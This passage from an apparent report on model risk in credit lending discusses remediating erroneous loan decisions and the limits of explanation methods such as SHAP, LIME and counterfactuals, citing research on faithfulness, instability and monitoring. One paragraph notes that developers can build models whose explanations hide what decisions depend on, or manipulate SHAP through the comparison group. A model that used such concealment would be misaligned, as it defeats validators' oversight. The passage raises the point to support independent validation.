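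While a bank waits for permission to correct an error in its model, it can avoid holding too little capital by adding a safety margin to the model's estimates, which works like an overlay. The supervisor can also require extra capital. If the model no longer meets the rules, the bank must report this and either present a plan to correct it or show that the effect is immaterial. The delay does more damage when the old model is too cautious, because the bank has to hold unnecessary capital until it gets permission. Supervisors accept this because otherwise banks could adjust their models whenever they wanted a lower requirement.

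### Putting past decisions right

After the repair, the lender with the wrong incomes still has to help the people it treated wrongly. If it started holding the website's rejections on Wednesday evening, it had already rejected about 480 applicants by mistake over two days. It had also accepted about 120 of the website's applicants and may have charged some of them too much.

Waiting for complaints would miss most of these people, since few applicants know that the lender misread their income. The lender should instead score every affected application again with the correct data and compare the result with the original decision. This produces three groups that need different treatment:

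- Applicants it should have accepted get an apology and an offer on the terms available that day. The lender also asks credit bureaus to remove any trace of the failed application.
- Borrowers it overcharged get a refund and a lower rate.
- Borrowers it should have rejected generally keep their loans, because the mistake was the lender's. A fault that understated incomes would produce few of these, but one that overstated them could produce many.

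Refunds are the easiest part to calculate. If a lender mistakenly charges 14% instead of 11% on a three-year loan of $10,000, the borrower pays $341.78 a month instead of $327.39. The difference is about $14 a month, or $518 over the whole loan. If the lender corrects the rate after six months, it owes the borrower about $86 and has to recalculate the remaining debt as if the rate had been 11% from the start.

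The loss to a rejected applicant is harder to measure. One person may have found a cheaper loan the next day, while another may have borrowed at 30% or lost the chance to buy a house. The lender's records don't contain this information, so the lender has to either ask the applicants or pay them all the same fixed sum. A fixed sum is faster but gives too little to those who suffered most.

The lender also has to find out where else the wrong outputs went. For example, another model may have used the same scores to set credit-card limits. RBI's draft would have made this easier by requiring firms to record which models supply data to which others. If an outside company used the scores, as lenders used Equifax's, only that company can correct its customers' terms.

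Customers' right to compensation differs between countries. In Britain, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith to put things right when they find they have caused customers foreseeable harm, even if nobody has complained. Mint reports that India's final guidance prohibits models that harm consumers and requires firms to have a process for complaints about customer-facing models.

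Compliance or legal staff should decide which customers qualify for compensation and how much they get, because the model's owner has an interest in keeping the number small. Someone independent can then take a random sample of customers the lender classed as unaffected and score their applications again. If 5 out of 200 were misclassified, the lender has probably missed about 2.5% of that group and needs to repeat the search.

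## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

Almost all the checks described so far work without anyone knowing why a model gave a particular output. Supporters of explainable models expect people to catch errors sooner if they can also see the reasons. For example, an underwriter who learns that a low income drove a refusal might notice that the income is wrong. For an explanation to catch an error in this way, four premises have to hold:

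1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model did.
2. The error leaves a visible trace in the explanation.
3. Someone who reads the explanation notices the trace.
4. That person then acts correctly and in time.

If each of the four premises held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, explanations would lead to the correction of about 41% of errors (0.8⁴).

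An explanation is certain to describe the model correctly when the model is simple enough to read, because the model is then its own explanation. Anyone with Bank of America's table of points could see how it scored an alert. Most machine-learning models are too large to read, so firms rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has run. These explanations can misdescribe the model even when its output is correct. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the methods UK firms used most in 2024 were feature importance, which ranks inputs by how much a model relies on them, and SHAP.

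### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a feature attribution method, meaning it gives each input a share of the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and the average prediction.

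Suppose a model uses two inputs, debt and late payments. The predicted risk is 2% with neither known, 4% with debt alone, 6% with late payments alone and 14% with both. The method has to divide a rise of 12 percentage points. Debt adds more when late payments are already known, so the software works through both orders and takes the average:

| Order in which the inputs become known | Rise from debt | Rise from late payments |
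|---|---|---|
| Debt, then late payments | 4 − 2 = 2 | 14 − 4 = 10 |
| Late payments, then debt | 14 − 6 = 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 |

Debt gets 5 points and late payments get 7, which add up to 12. The general formula for the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so debt gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5.

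Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

A model can't run with a blank input, so the software fills in each unknown value from a comparison group of other applicants, runs the model many times and averages the results. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations of known and unknown values, so general-purpose versions of SHAP try only a sample.

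### A faithful explanation of a wrong score

Suppose a credit bureau put someone else's late payments in this applicant's file by mistake. The explanation would still attribute 7 points to late payments, just as it would if the applicant had paid late. This describes the model correctly, because the model did use that record and the record did raise the predicted risk.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly. Here the error is in the record, so the attribution is still faithful, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. It lists late payments as something to check, but a reader also needs some reason to doubt them.

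An unfaithful explanation would be worse. If it gave debt 11 points and late payments 1, a reviewer with time to check only one record would wrongly choose the debt record over the late-payment record.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model with a simple formula that is meant to hold only near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

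1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant, for instance with a slightly different income or debt.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant. A common choice is exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.
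4. It fits a linear formula with only a few inputs to the weighted results. The coefficients are the explanation.

How important a feature looks in an explanation can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk for incomes below $40,000 and 6% for everyone else. If only copies with incomes within about $5,000 of the applicant's carry much weight, the explanation for someone earning $50,000 will give income almost no importance. For someone earning $44,000, who has the same 6% score, some of those copies fall below $40,000, so income looks important. A wider neighbourhood would make it look important for both.

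Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that often only a complete description of a model is completely faithful to it, so they aimed instead for explanations that are accurate near the case being explained. If the model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no linear formula that fits. The software can still measure how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies of the case and report the result.

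A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time. The software searches for similar inputs that the model would accept, usually changing as little as possible.

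Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how easily an applicant could read too much into a faithful explanation. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account, and explains that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. The applicant gets a raise to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. But the explanation applied only to a 32-year-old earning $50,000 with exactly $14,000, and a complicated model might reject the same person at 34, or with a higher income or even a higher balance.

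### Different reasons for the same decision

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of explanation methods and cite earlier research for each. Rudin (2019) argued that methods such as SHAP and LIME can misdescribe the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that small changes in the inputs can produce very different explanations, especially with methods that alter inputs to generate them. Molnar and colleagues (2020) warned that explanations may not generalise to other data. Bordt and colleagues (2022) addressed the lack of an agreed way to tell which explanation is correct, and Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that misleading explanations can look plausible.

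The reasons given for a prediction can change even when the inputs and the model stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, each time with a new random comparison group of 100 people. In one example from a German credit dataset, the top three reasons for a refusal in the first run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

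That example is extreme. For a neural network trained on the German data, the usual top reason came first in about 96% of runs. On a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it came first in only 70%, and two runs for the same person disagreed about the top reason 43% of the time. A better sampling method reduced the disagreement rate to 32%. The shares changed little between runs, but a small change can reorder inputs whose shares are nearly equal. The reordering matters most to a lender that sends applicants a short list of reasons.

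Consistent explanations are not necessarily correct. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the comparison group as a few typical cases instead of using random samples, the explanations were much more consistent. But for a decision tree, the top three reasons differed substantially from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples.

A lender can run SHAP several times and report only the reasons that keep appearing. In these tests, one explanation took about 10 seconds on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about 50 seconds per applicant, or about 11 hours for 800 rejected applicants. A lender could do this overnight for loans, but not while a customer waits for a card payment to go through. For models made of decision trees, such as gradient boosting, a faster algorithm can calculate the shares exactly, so reruns with the same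 settings give the same result.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models' AUCs were between 0.774 and 0.781, so a lender would have had little reason to prefer one to another. Some inputs ranked consistently by SHAP value across the models and others did not, depending on how important the input was.

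Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, found something similar with 10,000 simulated credit scores. In the formula that generated the scores, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than missed payments, but SHAP reversed that order for two of five accurate models. Li compares explanations with the true relationships in the data, and so counts this as a failure of faithfulness. But the models may have learned slightly different relationships, and SHAP may have described all five correctly. Someone looking for a fault in a model needs to know what that model learned, even if it differs from the truth.

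### The comparison group

SHAP explains why an applicant's score differs from the comparison group's average score, so changing the group can change the reasons. For example, if a model adds up weighted inputs and those inputs are independent, SHAP calculates each input's contribution as its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average.

Suppose each $1,000 of debt adds 0.2 percentage points to the predicted risk and each late payment adds 1 point. An applicant has $20,000 of debt and three late payments.

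| Comparison group | Average debt | Average late payments | Share for debt | Share for late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $15,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Applicants who were just approved | $5,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The main reason is late payments in the first comparison and debt in the second. Both explanations are faithful, but a reader who doesn't know the comparison group can't interpret either one.

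US lenders must choose a comparison whenever they refuse credit, because they have to give the applicant the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that the official commentary on the rules gives both comparisons as examples of acceptable methods. They favour comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified, since a refused applicant wants to know what was missing. Researchers at Wells Fargo published a procedure that allows this comparison, but their example uses a much stronger applicant.

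### Correlated inputs

When the software fills in unknown inputs, it often ignores how inputs are related. It may combine one person's $15,000 income with another's $900,000 mortgage and have the model score the result. The model's training data probably included no such person, so the score may be meaningless, but the software still uses it to produce the explanation.

The alternative, filling in values that fit what is known about the applicant, causes a different problem. Suppose a model uses late payments and ignores postcodes, and late payments are more common in some postcodes. Learning the applicant's postcode then changes the late payments the software fills in, which changes the average prediction, so postcode gets a share of the score although the model never uses it. A lender checking for an unlawful stand-in for ethnicity could wrongly blame the model. If the software filled in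 the inputs independently, postcode would correctly get zero.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations, which account for correlations between inputs, but they offered independence as a simplifying assumption, and much software uses it. The version that assumes independence describes what the model uses, while the original definition describes how knowing each input changes the expected score.

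*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives limited evidence on how much correlation between inputs matters. It scores faithfulness on a scale where random attributions get about 0 and the maximum is 1. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. The datasets also differ in other ways, and neither involves lending.

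### Disagreement between methods

Even with the same model, applicant and comparison group, two methods can give different answers. In the two-input example, there are at least three reasonable ways to measure what each input contributed:

| Measure, in percentage points | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when this input is the first one known | 2 | 4 |
| Fall when this input alone becomes unknown again | 8 | 10 |
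| SHAP's average | 5 | 7 |

All the figures are correct. The first row adds up to 6 and the second to 18, because debt and late payments are much worse together than apart. SHAP's shares add up to 12 because it splits that joint effect equally, which is a convention rather than a fact about the model.

Wilson (2025) describes explanation methods as "models of models" in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals. A method's designers make choices that affect which parts of the model a reader sees. Wilson also warns that firms may choose whichever method best hides a bias or satisfies a regulator.

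A dishonest developer can deliberately make explanations misleading. Researchers have built models whose standard explanations conceal what the decisions depend on, and others have manipulated SHAP's results by choosing a particular comparison group. Few developers would do this, but senior people at AXA Rosenberg hid a known error. Validators should therefore produce their own explanations, with a comparison group they choose, instead of relying on the developer's.

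### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

A firm can test whether its explanations are faithful in many ways, but the tests can give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight of them. Some check whether the shares an explanation assigns to the inputs predict how the score changes when the inputs change. Others remove the inputs the explanation names and check whether the score changes, or keep only those inputs and check whether it stays the same.

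Two of these tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a model starts at a 2% risk, adds 9 percentage points if an applicant has high debt, late payments or both, and adds 3 points for a short credit history. The model assigns a 14% risk to an applicant with all three problems. One explanation attributes this to high debt, and another attributes it to the short history.

| Explanation | Risk if only the named problem remains | Risk if only the named problem goes away |
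|---|---|---|
| High debt | 11% | 14% |
| Short history | 5% | 11% |

High debt is the better explanation if a faithful explanation should be enough to account for the score, because high debt produces 11% on its own. If removing the reason should change the score, short history is better, because paying off the debt would not change the score while the late payments remain.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation is supposed to mean. The test should then match the purpose. A customer who wants to improve a score needs an explanation that passes the second test, while an auditor asking what could have justified a refusal might prefer one that passes the first.

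The wrong choice can direct people away from an error. In another of their examples, a higher score is worse. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. A short history and heavy use of available credit add 4, but only when they occur together. The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values, so it would assign 2 units to the short history and 2 to the heavy credit use. A letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. If the record of credit use was false, correcting it would remove 4 units, more than correcting either named reason, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

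A method can also score well because it resembles the test. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME with feature ablation, which removes inputs and records how the output changes. Ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for faithfulness, while LIME's scores varied most. If the faithfulness test also works by removing inputs, that similarity may partly explain ablation's high scores.

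### Why a simple explanation must sometimes be wrong

Better methods could reduce many of these problems, but Rao (2025) proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. If a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, its program would produce the model's outputs and be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible.

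The proof does not show how often the explanation is wrong or by how much. The explanation might be wrong for half of all applicants, or for only one hypothetical applicant. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate if it covers only a small region, such as applicants similar to one person.

The errors can become more common when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a short rule describes a lender's model correctly for 98% of applicants, and the other 2% are all self-employed people with irregular incomes. If that group grows to 20% of applicants, the rule will be wrong for 20%, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed. Li proves a general version of this result. A lender that checks its explanations only once, before launch, could therefore be relying on inaccurate ones just when input drift gives it a reason to examine the model.

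Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked how much an explanation narrows down what a model might be doing. If a reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of any size, one applicant's SHAP values do not narrow it down by their definition. The same is true of counterfactuals for models whose outputs change smoothly. Both can become informative if the reader also knows something about the model's behaviour, for example that it is stable around the applicant.

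For generative systems, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the system performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They use length as a minimum test of whether people can understand an explanation, since nobody can absorb one that runs to millions of pages. Leaving out small terms, their result is:

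prediction shortfall + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs

If the correct outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. This matters most for systems that write long text or make images. A credit model outputs one number, which takes very little information to describe, so the inequality barely restricts its explanations and Rao's result is more relevant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative systems.

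### Approximate explanations for a stated purpose

Suzuki and Wang still recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, without aiming for complete faithfulness. A firm can then set a tolerance for errors in explanations, as it does for errors in a model's estimates.

How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends on its purpose. If a lender has to give an applicant the two main reasons for a refusal, it doesn't matter whether late payments account for 7 points or 6.5, but it does matter if they drop from first place to fourth when someone reruns the software. If validators want to know whether a model uses postcodes, they may not need an attribution at all. They can change only the postcode for thousands of past applicants and see whether any scores change.

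Günther and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a card to each explanation that states which conclusions the explanation supports. One card, for a small decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that a larger balance would also work, that opening a current account could undo the benefit, and that a new job or more dependants might change the decision. The firm has to establish these limits so that the applicant doesn't have to guess them.

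With a small tree, the developer can do this easily by reading off the conditions. With a larger model, the bank can at least test the advice against likely changes in the applicant's circumstances. For the 32-year-old who needs $14,000, it could score 1,000 variations with ages from 32 to 36, incomes from $45,000 to $60,000 and balances from $14,000 to $20,000. The advice is probably safe if the model accepts 990 of them, but the bank should not give it if the model accepts only 600. Even with 990 acceptances, the advice could fail because the bank may have replaced the model by the time the applicant comes back.

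A rough explanation is often enough for finding errors. In the case of the false late payments, a reviewer would need to check the same record whether the explanation gave it a share of 6 points or 8, as long as the record appeared on the list.

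## Whether errors show up in explanations

A faithful explanation can help someone find an error only if the error changes the explanation. The explanation did not reveal that the late payments were false, because real late payments would have produced the same explanation. Researchers test whether errors change explanations by planting a known fault in a model or its data and comparing the model's explanations with those of a sound model.

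### What each kind of error could leave behind

| Source of error | Trace in one explanation | Trace in thousands of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| False data about one customer | Same as for a true record | None |
| Faulty feed or code | Often looks plausible | One input's share jumps on a particular day |
| Logic that was wrong from the start | A strange reason, to someone who knows the subject | The same strange reason again and again |
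| Concept drift | None | None, if the applicants stay the same |
| Misuse of a sound model | None | Perhaps different shares, because the customers differ |

Unit mistakes are easier to spot in many explanations than in one. When the price-comparison website sent monthly incomes instead of annual ones, a single refusal that listed low income as the main reason would have looked normal, but almost every refusal through that website would have listed the same reason. To reveal the mistake, the explanation software has to use exactly the data that the live model used. If it reran the model on correct annual incomes from another database, its explanations would look normal but would not describe the lender's actual decisions.

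Concept drift doesn't show up in SHAP explanations because SHAP calculates each feature's share of a prediction from the model, the applicant's data and the comparison group. None of these includes what borrowers did later. If default rates double among applicants with the same data, every explanation stays the same.

### Faults planted in image models

The best-known experiments used pictures and are now several years old. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs. In one version, they put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown these backgrounds with no animal in them, the network gave the label of the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

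Researchers tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, by comparing each explanation with the one they expected from a model that relied on the image background. Similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical and random images score almost 0. By this measure, all 15 methods exposed the model's reliance on the background.

The methods did much worse with mislabelled training examples. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared explanations of the same picture from a model trained with its correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the explanations gave little sign of which labels were wrong. Loan files have the same problem. The explanation of a borrower's score does not use the recorded outcome, so it will not show that a clerk entered a default as a repayment.

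Researchers damaged models by resetting their internal values, and some explanation methods designed for neural networks gave nearly the same explanations as before. When the researchers gave models kinds of pictures that were not in their training data, some explanations looked normal, but their rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated to the rankings in normal explanations.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't sell) to 5 (definitely sell). They firmly rejected the model trained on mislabelled data, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They were less sure about the model that relied on image backgrounds, and some recommended it. An underwriter can't look at an applicant and see that a predicted default risk is wrong, so these results may not carry over to lending.

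### Finding wrong labels in tables of data

A different kind of explanation does better with wrong labels. It attributes a prediction to past cases instead of to inputs. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, tested this on 38 datasets in table form, using models that consult labelled examples each time they make a prediction. They flipped 20% of the labels and gave each example a score:

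score = influence of the example on its own prediction × (predicted outcome − recorded outcome)²

The score is high when an example's recorded outcome disagrees with what the other examples suggest. A wrongly labelled example scored higher than a correctly labelled one 88% of the time with one model and 89% with another, compared with 50% by chance. Two slower methods, which rerun the model many times with examples left out, did about as well with the first model (88% and 90%) but worse with the second (76% and 80%). They also took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long. Two other methods did much worse. For one, the figure was 60% with the first model; for the other, it was 47% with the first and 37% with the second.

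This method should work less well on loans, because low-risk borrowers sometimes default. Suppose 1,000 borrowers with identical data each have a 5% risk of default, 50 of them default, and the lender wrongly records another 10 as defaults. All 60 get the same high score, so only one in six flagged records is wrong. Even so, checking 60 files is much quicker than checking 1,000.

### Faults that nobody suspects

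In 2020 the researchers knew where to look for the fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the tester doesn't know where to look. Using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, they trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

When a tester had pictures with the tag, the explanations usually highlighted the tag, even for models that ignored it. The table shows, for four attribution methods, how closely the explanations of tagged pictures resembled an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag.

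| Pictures | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

With the dog pictures, a tester could hardly have told a faulty model from a sound one. The methods also worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. The explanations could not highlight the tag if the tester had only pictures without it.

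The researchers then asked 200 people to rate models and warned only some of them about possible hidden signals. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 out of 5. Among people who weren't warned, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. The warning led people to reject the model, with a median of 2, only when they used a method that tests whether a concept affects the predictions, and that method requires someone to name the concept first.

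A hidden fault may also affect very few cases. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, removed every negative example containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. The model learned to treat the word as a sign of a good review, and its accuracy on reviews containing it fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing. The explanations made this obvious, but only in reviews that contained the word, which were fewer than 3.3% of the total.

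If 3.3% of cases are affected, a validator who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has a 49% chance of seeing at least one affected case (1 − 0.967²⁰). One odd explanation is easy to dismiss, and the chance of seeing at least three affected cases in 100 explanations is only about 64%. Grouping similar explanations before reading them could help.

Idahl and colleagues argue that explanations are most useful for models that are right for the wrong reasons, because faults that make predictions wrong will show up in ordinary performance measures. An example is the accurate score that relies on a stand-in for ethnicity.

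None of these experiments used financial models. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, tests with experts on real-world tasks are still rare in any field.

### An expert with a specific suspicion

Explanations are most likely to help when an expert already suspects a particular fault and the fault has a large effect, such as an input that leaks the answer. Suppose a lender builds a model to predict defaults from 400 inputs, one of which counts calls from its collections department. Borrowers who defaulted have high counts in the old records because the calls came after they missed payments. The model has an AUC of 0.98 on the loans held back for testing, since those records contain the same leak. New applicants have had no calls, so the model will do far worse in production.

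Validators who see an AUC of 0.98 should suspect a leak, because default models rarely rank borrowers that well. If they sort the 400 inputs by average SHAP share, the collections calls will probably come first, and anyone who knows how the department works will see the problem. They could instead ask when the lender records each input, but the ranking shows them where to start. Without the ranking, the lender might not discover the fault until the first live loans defaulted.

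The 2022 experiments suggest how to carry out such a check. The validators should choose cases that contain the suspected signal, here borrowers with many calls, and explain the outcome it points to, here high risk. Attributions can highlight an input that the model hardly uses, so the validators should then retrain the model without the calls. If the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.72, the original model relied on the calls.

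### Faithful explanations and biased models

Research on hate-speech detection suggests that choosing the most faithful explanation method can be a mistake when the goal is to find bias. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied language models that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. To measure bias directly, they replaced words for one social group with words for another and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then checked whether explanations gave those words more importance in the comments where the swap changed the prediction more.

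The table shows some of the results on racial bias for BERT, an older language model. The faithfulness score measures how much the prediction weakens when the explanation's highest-ranked words are hidden.

| Explanation method | Faithfulness score (higher is better) | Correlation with measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients (average) | 10.7 | 0.45 |
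| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.8 | 0.66 |

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the prediction. Ignoring whether the change was up or down greatly lowered its score on one test of faithfulness, but made it the best method for finding bias. This version did better on a second test of faithfulness. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B, averaged integrated gradients was the third most faithful method on the first test, but its correlation with bias was only 0.04.

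One reason for the mismatch is that a faithfulness test covers every word in a comment, while the bias check concerns only a few. The researchers also had to list those few words in advance, so they were using the explanations to confirm a bias they already suspected. For picking the least biased of several models, no explanation method consistently did as well as swapping those words and measuring the change. Changing only the postcodes of past applicants is the same kind of direct test.

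### Monitoring attributions automatically

Software can look for changes that are too small or too scattered for a person to notice by recording the attributions for every decision and raising an alert when their distribution shifts. Monitoring attributions has an advantage over monitoring inputs because attributions reflect how much the model uses each input. If a lender changes how it records applicants' web browsers, the population stability index for that input may rise sharply. But if the model ignores browsers, their SHAP share stays at zero and the software raises no alert.

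*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) trains a second model to distinguish recent explanations from older ones. If its AUC is about 0.5, it can't distinguish them, and the explanations haven't changed. If the AUC is clearly higher, the second model's weights show which inputs are responsible for the change.

They planted three changes in artificial data, with 50,000 cases before and after each:

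- Two inputs became slightly correlated, though each kept its own distribution. Tests on each input separately found nothing (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the attributions had clearly changed.
- An input that the model did not use changed. The input test raised an alarm, and the attributions rightly did not.
- Two inputs changed in opposite directions, so the scores looked the same as before. The attributions of both inputs moved.

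Attributions therefore did better than single-input tests in two cases and better than score monitoring in the third. But score monitoring also detected the new correlation, and a lending example shows how it can. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for applicants with no problems, 4% for those with high debt, 6% for those with late payments and 14% for those with both. Out of 1,000 applicants, the number with both problems rises from 40 to 100, while each problem still affects 200. The PSI of each input is therefore 0, but the PSI of the scores is 0.12, above the usual mark of 0.10 for a small change. The PSI of debt's SHAP share, measured against an applicant with neither problem, is only 0.08, so a lender that already monitors its scores would gain little from monitoring attributions in this case.

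Attribution monitoring is also inherently limited because, with a fixed model and comparison group, attributions can change only if the inputs do. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept drift. A joint test of all the inputs could, in principle, find every change that the attributions show. In their experiments, the joint test did find the new correlation, but it also raised an alarm about the unused input. Monitoring attributions can thus reduce irrelevant alarms and identify the inputs responsible, but it doesn't detect any kind of error that input tests would, in principle, miss.

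### Results on credit and card data

Tests on financial data are less encouraging, partly because they use cruder summaries. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) either added random noise to models' inputs or rescaled and shifted them, without retraining the models. They then checked whether the five inputs with the largest average SHAP values stayed the same. The table shows six of their 22 cases.

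| Data and change | Model | AUC before and after | Top five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, noise | Random forest | 0.757, 0.757 | Same order |
| German credit, noise | Gradient boosting | 0.720, 0.711 | Same order |
| German credit, rescaled | Random forest | 0.757, 0.730 | Same five, three in the same place |
| German credit, rescaled | Gradient boosting | 0.720, 0.679 | Four of the five, one in the same place |
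| Consumer spending, rescaled | Gradient boosting | 0.854, 0.795 | Same order |
| Artificial data, noise | Random forest | 0.947, 0.846 | Same order |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that stable explanations can be misleading, and the last two rows support this. On the German credit data, though, the ranking stayed the same when the model performed about as well as before and changed when it got clearly worse, which is what a manager would want. Their system combines several checks, including a classifier that compares new inputs with old ones, and it raised an alert in all 22 cases. They did not test it on unchanged data, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

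A ranking can also stay the same when an input's contribution changes a lot. If an input's average share rises from 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points while the input ranked just above it stays at 2.0, the order does not change. This may explain a result in *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit-risk models. The SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996, but by 2018 borrowers' use of their available credit had a PSI of 0.33 compared with the training period. An input monitor would have reported a substantial change and a ranking monitor almost none. The PSI alone does not show whether the model had become less accurate, so either monitor could have been right.

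Averages can also hide changes among rare cases. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tracked attributions over 21 months of simulated card payments, about 0.5% of them fraudulent. The average monthly change was 0.012 for all payments and 0.057 for frauds, where 0 means no change. Some of this gap probably comes from sample size, since the overall figure used 2,000 payments a month and the fraud figure only 258 to 592. With 1,000 payments, the overall figure rose to 0.017, and extending that pattern to 400 gives about 0.027. After allowing for sample size, the explanations for frauds may therefore have changed about twice as much as those for all payments, rather than about five times as much.

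Because confirmed frauds come in late, a bank could instead monitor the 1% of payments with the highest scores, for which Wu found a change of 0.043. Retraining the model monthly tripled the overall change to 0.037, so a bank would also need a new baseline after each release to avoid mistaking its own updates for drift.

None of these three studies measured whether alerts based on attributions come sooner, or with fewer false alarms, than alerts based on inputs and scores in financial data. Until a study does, a firm has little reason to replace its existing monitors, though attributions may help its staff investigate an alert.

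### Explaining the errors instead of the scores

Attributions can detect concept drift if they explain the model's errors instead of its predictions. Once the outcome is known, the software divides the size of each error among the inputs. An input with a negative share made the prediction more accurate, and one with a positive share made it less accurate.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The researchers trained it on one year of data and simulated using it for the next three. Partway through, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms, a typical data-feed fault. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error due to one of the rooms jumped as soon as it began.

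The same method found two real problems that nobody had known about. One was a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records. The other was concept drift. New technology and staffing had changed how long a certain heart procedure took, so an input that had once improved the predictions gradually began to make them worse.

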